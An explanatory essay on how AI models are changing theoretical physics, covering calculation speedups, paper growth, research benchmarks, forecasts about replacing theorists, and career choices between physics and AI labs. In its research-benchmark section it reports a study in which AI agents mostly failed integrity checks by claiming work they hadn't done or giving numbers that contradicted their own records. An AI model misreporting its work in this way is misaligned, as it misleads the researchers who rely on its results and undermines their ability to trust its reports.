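Emre Onur Kahya, a physicist in Istanbul, spent a year and 500 handwritten pages on the main calculation of his doctoral thesis. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the calculation in ten hours, Kagan-Kans reports. Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models to search the literature and do calculations that might once have been too long. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Claude in recent papers. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoc at Virginia Tech, told APS News that a coding task of four or five hours could take 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot.

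Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the faulty solutions in Raju's test. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day and nearly always gets a comment back. A model asked to find mistakes tends to report some, so this doesn't mean that nearly all his papers are wrong. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard theorist, counted 20 sessions running on his computer during an interview, each with 10 to 20 AI agents, according to 果壳's *数学已被 AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese account of Kagan-Kans's interviews.

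As a result, physicists posted about 30 percent more papers in the high-energy theory section of arXiv, the main site for new physics papers, between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, annual growth had never exceeded 8 percent. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but that the science is probably sound. Nobody has time to read them all. The migration may have reduced the field's output by a few hundred papers a year, but the number of papers is no longer a useful measure of the damage.

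AI has also made some theorists more secretive. Karch told Kagan-Kans that anyone who hears a colleague's idea can immediately set AI agents to work on it, so people with a big idea have to say less about it. That could seriously harm a field where people have long solved problems by asking colleagues down the hall.

The models have also answered questions that people had left open. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that in one kind of theoretical universe, hot gas gives way to a black hole above a critical temperature. Physicists can study the same change in an equivalent quantum theory without gravity. By 2003 they knew which calculation would show whether the change in that theory is sudden or gradual, but it was too laborious for anyone to finish. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that copies of Claude, checking one another's steps, had completed the calculation and found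 that the change is sudden. 返朴's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese essay on AI in physics, points out that the problem was clearly stated and a second team could check the answer.

The theorists who moved, Kaplan among them, deserve some credit for these tools, but it is impossible to say how much.

### Calculation and research

Tests of whole research projects give much lower scores. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own work. Each task requires a model to read the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. Each model setup got three attempts per task, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27 percent). The models' knowledge of physics was usually sufficient, but their reasoning lacked rigor and an expert's intuition. The tasks include experimental and computational physics, so the result for theory alone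 could differ.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026) reports a worse result. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to existing scientific papers, in subjects such as quantum computing and plasma physics. None of the 135 met all the conditions the scientists had set. In 114 cases the agent failed an integrity check, most often because it claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

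Chandra and colleagues suggest why AI models' skill at calculation hasn't yet led to a breakthrough in physics. A theorist first has to choose a question and turn it into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting. In the team's experience, AI models are poor at changing direction like this and tend to propose problems about dull details. The team admits it can't quantify these impressions.

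Daniel Harlow, who works on quantum gravity at MIT, says that he may have done 95 percent of the work by the time he can start calculating. If so, a model that did all his calculations instantly would save him only 5 percent of the work. Someone who spends most of their time calculating could save far more.

Quantum gravity also lacks a way to check the answer. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI, posted a proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. He had worked out several of the calculations and proofs with Astra over several months. According to 返朴, other physicists objected that he had postponed or assumed the hardest steps. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but experts will have to argue about whether this theory describes gravity, and no experiment is likely to settle it soon.

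### What students used to do

Calculations like those in Raju's test used to make good first projects. A student learned the literature and the methods, and sometimes got a small original result. Chandra and colleagues write that supervisors should no longer assign such problems unless everyone understands that the purpose is practice.

Karch believes students come to understand concepts by working through enough routine problems, and he doesn't see how they could skip that stage. Raju has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of what they would face. Some students now write training problems for AI companies at $80 to $100 an hour, according to 果壳. Karch calls this good extra money but not a career.

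AI may therefore reduce the number of young theorists even if no AI company hires any of them. Raju's decision is a single case, but a department where ten professors made the same decision would produce fewer theorists for years. In the data, this would look much like the brain drain that Cesarotti fears.

### Kaplan's forecast and von Hippel's reply

In January 2026 Kaplan said there was a roughly 50 percent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. He told Wolchover that AI would need little human help to write papers as good as Witten's or Nima Arkani-Hamed's. Kaplan knows both physics and the models, but he also owns a large share of a company that sells them.

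In *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, published on 4gravitons, Matt von Hippel granted for the sake of argument that AI would write papers physicists found as exciting and reliable as Witten's, then asked who would lose a job. Witten is retired, so there is no salary to cut. Universities budget separately for staff and equipment, and current researchers influence which subjects get new posts. Universities also want to hire people who can win grants, which an AI can't apply for.

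AI could also replace theorists by doing most of their work while they keep their jobs. Von Hippel expects this to happen faster in some subfields than in others, because some will forbid AI-written papers and others will reward them. Outsiders could use AI to flood the field with good papers, but he thinks they would choose famous topics and leave the rest alone. He suspects that studying with someone as brilliant and charismatic as Arkani-Hamed led Kaplan to imagine that universities simply hire whoever does the best research, but von Hippel thinks it is rarely obvious which research is best.

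Von Hippel's argument offers theorists less security than it might seem to. He warned that people who already want to cut funding could use AI as an excuse long before it can match Witten. Raju's pause in taking students shows that a well-meaning physicist can also act early. If hiring and funding decisions determine when jobs disappear, that could happen even before AI can do the work.

The technical half of Kaplan's forecast looks stronger for calculation than it did in January, but it remains unproven for research. Schwartz expects AI to do most of the creative steps and write papers alone by summer 2027. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a physics meeting in March 2026, replied to Schwartz that asking good questions was still entirely a human skill. He argued that models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists depart from it. Yet both men said that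 AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*), which is shorter than most physicists' careers.

### Choosing between physics and AI now

A theorist whose main strength is long, accurate calculation has less reason to stay in physics than a year ago. But AI is also taking over research tasks at the companies theorists might join. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder tasks that involved writing code to run trained models.

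Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so the 46 percent isn't a share of all AI research. Still, the change in seven months is large. OpenAI had already announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. People at the company still set the priorities and judge the results.

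Outside tests show a similar gap between AI's performance on tasks and on research. Owen's (2026) early answer to the question in his title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, is no. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but that researchers often have to abandon a promising idea or try an unusual one before they know whether it will work.

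Theorists in both fields therefore face much the same problem. Yao Shunyu moved to AI partly because he could test an idea by training a model. Quick tests also make it easier for AI to learn the work, since a computer can score thousands of attempts. The parts of AI research that attracted physicists because ideas could be tested quickly may thus be easier to automate than quantum gravity.

The timing matters most for someone finishing a PhD. If they graduate in 2027 and stay in physics, they would typically get a tenure-track job in 2032 or 2033, several years after Kaplan's forecast runs out. If they join a lab instead, they would have at most 15 months before OpenAI's target date. The lab would pay them much more in the meantime, and they would have models months ahead of anything the public can use, according to *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026).

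Established theorists can use AI models without leaving physics, as Andrew Strominger did. OpenAI gives Karch an expensive subscription for free, and Anthropic has given Schwartz computing credit. Younger theorists may not get such offers, and Chandra and colleagues worry that harder problems will need more computing power than many physicists can afford. Theory used to be cheap enough for people at poorer institutions to compete.

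The choice also depends on what somebody wants from physics. Kagan-Kans asked Schwartz, Maldacena and Harlow whether they would accept an answer to quantum gravity if it ended human physics. Schwartz said he would. Maldacena didn't mind who produced the knowledge as long as people could understand it. Harlow said he probably wouldn't even look at the answer and would go play the piano in a bar. But he doesn't regret the end of long calculations, because he would rather think about the concepts. A young theorist who feels the same way still has a good reason to stay, but will have to convince a hiring committee without the kind of calculations that used to earn theorists a reputation.
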